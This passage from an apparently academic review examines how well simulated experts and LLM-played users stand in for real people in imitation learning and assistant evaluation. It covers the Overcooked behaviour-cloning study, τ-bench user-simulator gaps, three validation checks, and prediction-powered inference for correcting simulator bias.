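Such measurements can be hard to translate into simulation settings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) notes that 10% of wrong labels can significantly harm learning, whereas human labellers disagree with each other about 25% of the time. The first percentage is an error rate, while the second is a disagreement rate. If every question has one right answer and two people each err independently at rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% therefore gives 18% disagreement, and 25% disagreement implies an error rate of about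 15%. B-Pref's 10% would then be somewhat low but not absurd. But no error rate correctly describes people who disagree because they want different things.

Even without realistic settings, researchers can use a series of simulated experts to find how large a fault a method tolerates, then run a fairly small human study to check whether people exceed that level. Bignold and colleagues' results can be read this way. Yes-or-no judgements became harmful somewhere between 60% and 40% accuracy, and the students were right 48.5% of the time, which makes the average bonus for a good action about −0.03. With a simulated adviser at this accuracy, a learner that used each judgement once never found the best solution. A learner that stored the judgements and gradually stopped following them still learned faster than one with no help, so the limit depends on the learner as well as the teacher.

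Cai and colleagues could test AIM in the same way. They could make its neural expert take over later and later until AIM no longer outperformed ThriftyDAgger, then measure whether people ever take over that late.

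## Stand-ins fitted to human data and how to check them

Hand-set faults are only as realistic as the programmer's choices. Researchers can instead record people doing a task and train a network to predict what they do, including their mistakes. The network succeeds if it acts as people would, even when a better action exists. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* points out that this approach needs a lot of recorded interaction, and that it is hard to see why the network chose an action or to adjust one habit at a time.

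### A cloned partner in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used behavior cloning to imitate people playing a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve, which takes three onions and 20 steps to cook. The clone was the trained agent's partner rather than its teacher, but it replaced a person during training, as a simulated expert does.

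The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, or about 18,000 steps per kitchen. They split the games randomly into two halves and used behaviour cloning to fit a separate model to each. The learner trained with one model and played with the other, the "proxy human", only in tests, so it could not score well just by exploiting the quirks of its training partner.

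They compared this learner with agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a small group of other learning agents. Those agents did very well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a plain clone of human play. The learner that had practised with the human model did much better with the proxy human. In most kitchens, it had to practise with a copy of itself first, because otherwise it tended to let a competent human model do all the work.

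Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two. Its lead was smaller than it had been with the proxy human, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt to an awkward partner. In one cramped kitchen, the agents trained without human data always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy human never learned this, so the simulated test probably exaggerated the rivals' weakness.

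The human result is also less certain than the simulated one. The lead over self-play was significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, but p was 0.06 with those games included. The researchers also improved the agents' settings and reran only the simulated test, so the agents in the two tests differed slightly. And the clone acts more erratically than a self-play partner, so some of the benefit may have come from its unpredictability rather than its resemblance to a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, but they did not train an agent with an equally erratic partner that was unlike people.

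### Where a clone is least reliable

A clone of a person suffers from distribution shift, like any other cloned policy. In Overcooked, the clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

They also built a planning agent that used one clone to predict its partner's moves. The agent played well with that clone, but with the proxy human it often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. This happened partly because the planner and its partner always chose their most likely action, so nothing broke the loop.

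This weakness matters more for a teacher than for a partner, because a teacher has to correct a learner in trouble. Suppose a cloned teacher gives the wrong action in 2% of the states that people visited and in 50% of all others. A good learner that spends 5% of its steps in states that people did not visit would get wrong answers about 4% of the time, while a beginner that spends 60% of its steps there would get them 31% of the time. A method that keeps the learner close to familiar states would then look better partly because its teacher makes fewer mistakes.

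Recordings of people correcting learners would cover more of the right states than recordings of people driving well. Carroll and colleagues propose going further by having people play with the current agent at regular intervals and retraining the human model on the new games. This applies DAgger's remedy to the model of the human. But it also requires people to return each time a new method leads the learner into new states, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

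A cloned teacher would also need a rule for when to take over. To fit one, researchers would have to record the steps at which a supervisor watched without intervening, along with enough of the preceding steps to capture impatience or lost trust. In Overcooked both players acted throughout, so the recordings contain no decisions about whether to take over.

### Language models that play the user

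Research on AI assistants is the most active recent area for testing programs as replacements for people. In these tests, a second language model plays the user. It usually makes requests and reacts to the assistant instead of demonstrating the right action, so the results do not transfer directly to driving. But these studies often include hundreds of real people, which imitation experiments rarely do.

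Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether fitting a simulated user to human data improves the assistant trained with it. They built two simulated users from the same language model. They only instructed one to play a person, and trained the other further on people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant with each simulated user.

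In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the instructed user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the assistant trained with the fitted user won 58.1%. On a benchmark drawn from real conversations, building the simulated user on a larger model improved training with the fitted user but made no difference with an instructed one. The study is the closest parallel to imitation research because the simulated person took part in training and real people judged the result.

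Other studies use simulated users only for testing. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service problems such as changing an order. They kept the assistant fixed and ran each task five times with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With human participants in the United States as customers, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time.

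The two averages are close, but within the six levels of difficulty, the success rates with real and simulated customers differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. Some of this difference may be random, since a task with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

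The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but for 24.5% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures could spend time on the wrong problems. The simulated customers also matched speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

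*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger assistant and found a larger overall gap on τ-bench. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models as the customer, and less than 50% with two small models not trained for the role. With models trained to imitate users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people.

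*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why commercial models make the tasks easier. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people, cooperated more, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong.

The choice of language model for a simulated user can matter a great deal. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an assistant guide a simulated user through cooking tasks in a virtual kitchen. In 90 episodes, they changed only the language model that played the user.

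| Model playing the user | Finished in time (%) | Finished at all (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2 | 27.8 |

Most of the range comes from Qwen, a much smaller model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen had trouble following the complex instructions for playing a user. Among the other three models, the largest gap is 7.8 points, only about 1.2 times its standard error if the episodes are independent. The choice among capable models may therefore matter much less than the choice among all four, but someone who tested only with Qwen would have thought the assistant almost useless.

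### Three checks that can disagree

Researchers can compare a simulated person with real ones in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** does it act as people do in the same situations?
- **Scores:** does a method achieve the same result with it as with people?
- **Ranking:** does it put competing methods in the same order as people do?

Passing one check does not guarantee passing another. Suppose three methods have these success rates with people and with two simulated experts:

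| Method | People | Expert X | Expert Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Scores with Expert X are off by 0.20 every time but rank the methods perfectly, while scores with Expert Y are off by only about 0.05 on average but put the wrong method first. The PPL experiment resembles the Expert X case because every method scored higher with the neural expert than with humans, but the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.92.

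An assistant can also have the same success rate with a simulated user as with people but fail in different sessions. In 100 sessions, for example, it could succeed 60 times with each, yet fail in a completely different set of 40. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a simulated user reproduces the overall success rate and the individual failures.

Zhou and colleagues measured behaviour and ranking for six simulated users. They scored behaviour twice, once for patterns across all sessions and once for how well each simulated user kept to the goals, requirements and style of the person it represented. For the ranking, they compared nine assistants and took the reference order from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per assistant. All scores run from 0 to 100. The three profile-based users are the researchers' own and differ only in the language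 model.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Overall behaviour | Match to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulated user came first on all three measures. MIMESIS-9B, the model that Phan and colleagues trained to imitate people, tied for second on overall behaviour but came last on ranking. SimulatorArena's lead on ranking is modest. Its Kendall's tau of 0.67 corresponds to putting 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine assistants in the right order, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 version. The same language model classified the reactions of real and simulated users, so its errors could affect both rankings.

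One pair of sessions shows how a simulated user can sound natural and still be a poor judge. A real user had asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. The simulated user called the result "perfect" both when one assistant delivered the image files and when another supplied only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. A simulated user that approves everything can't help anyone tell a good assistant from a bad one.

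A fault in a simulation can raise its behaviour scores. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the simulated users talked for longer than real people. When the researchers deliberately ended the sessions too early, the conversations became closer to human ones in length and content, and the behaviour scores rose. A simulation can also resemble people in one respect but not in another. When Zheng and colleagues compared their simulated cooks with 45 people, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.89 for the length of what they said but only 0.05 for how often they spoke.

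The ranking check is enough to support a claim about which method is better. A claim about effort also needs the score check, applied to expert steps. The behaviour check is most useful for finding out why another check failed.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few human ones

If a simulated expert fails the score check, its results can still be useful. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few accurate measurements with many cheap, possibly biased predictions. The corrected estimate is

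average of the simulated runs + average of (human result − simulated result) over matched runs

The second term measures the simulation's bias on a small sample and removes it from the large one.

Suppose researchers train a method 1,000 times with a simulated expert, each time on a different random set of roads, and the average success rate is 0.80. They then choose 20 more sets of roads at random and train the method twice on each, once with a person and once with the simulated expert. The averages are 0.60 with people and 0.78 with the simulated expert. The corrected estimate is

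0.80 + (0.60 − 0.78) = 0.62

It is slightly higher than the 0.60 people achieved because the 20 sets of roads seem to have been a little harder than usual. A human-supervised PPL run took 12 minutes, so the 20 human runs would take four hours and 1,000 would take 200 hours.

The correction does not require a realistic simulation. On average it gives the right answer however biased the simulated expert is, provided that the matched runs are a random sample of the same conditions. A poor simulation makes the estimate less precise. The squared standard error is

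s²/20 + v²/1,000

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between matched results and v is that of the simulated results. Suppose success rates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.20 with people and 0.15 with the simulated expert. The 20 human runs alone would then have a standard error of 0.045. The value of s, and so the benefit of the simulation, depends on how closely the matched results rise and fall together:

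| Correlation between matched results | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 0.056 |

With no correlation, the researchers would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulation and reporting the human average. Even with a correlation of 0.8, almost all the uncertainty comes from the 20 matched runs. Increasing the simulated runs from 1,000 to 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.027, while increasing the matched runs from 20 to 80 would reduce it to 0.014.

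The number of people matters as well as the number of runs. If five drivers complete four runs each, and half the variance in the differences comes from the driver, the standard error at a correlation of 0.8 rises from 0.027 to 0.043. Twenty drivers with one run each would keep it at 0.027.

Researchers can correct a method's lead over a rival in the same way. If the lead is 0.24 over many simulated runs, and in the matched runs it is 0.22 with the simulated expert and 0.12 with people, the corrected lead is 0.24 − (0.22 − 0.12) = 0.14.

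In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robot policies trained by imitation. They tested each policy on a physical robot in a small number of situations, recreated those situations in a physics simulator, and added many more simulated tests. The method gave about the same precision with 20–25% fewer physical trials. In one case, the simulator was too inaccurate to improve on the physical trials alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction for simulator error with robots that handle objects.

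Both of these studies simulate the physical world, not the teacher. None of the experiments that trained learners with both simulated and human experts, from PPL to IBMARL, used the correction. The published averages for PPL would give a correction of 0.76 − 0.81 = −0.05, but they do not show how closely individual results match, which is needed to calculate the correction's uncertainty.

Matching simulated runs to real ones may also be harder when the simulation replaces a teacher rather than a robot. A physical robot and its simulated copy can start with the same object in the same place and run the same policy. In interactive imitation learning, a person and a neural expert may intervene at different moments, after which their learners train on different data and visit different states. If every run uses the same task, matched runs may share little beyond a random seed, and the correlation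 between their results could be close to zero. Varying the roads or objects from one matched pair to the next should raise the correlation, because both teachers would face the same easy and hard cases.
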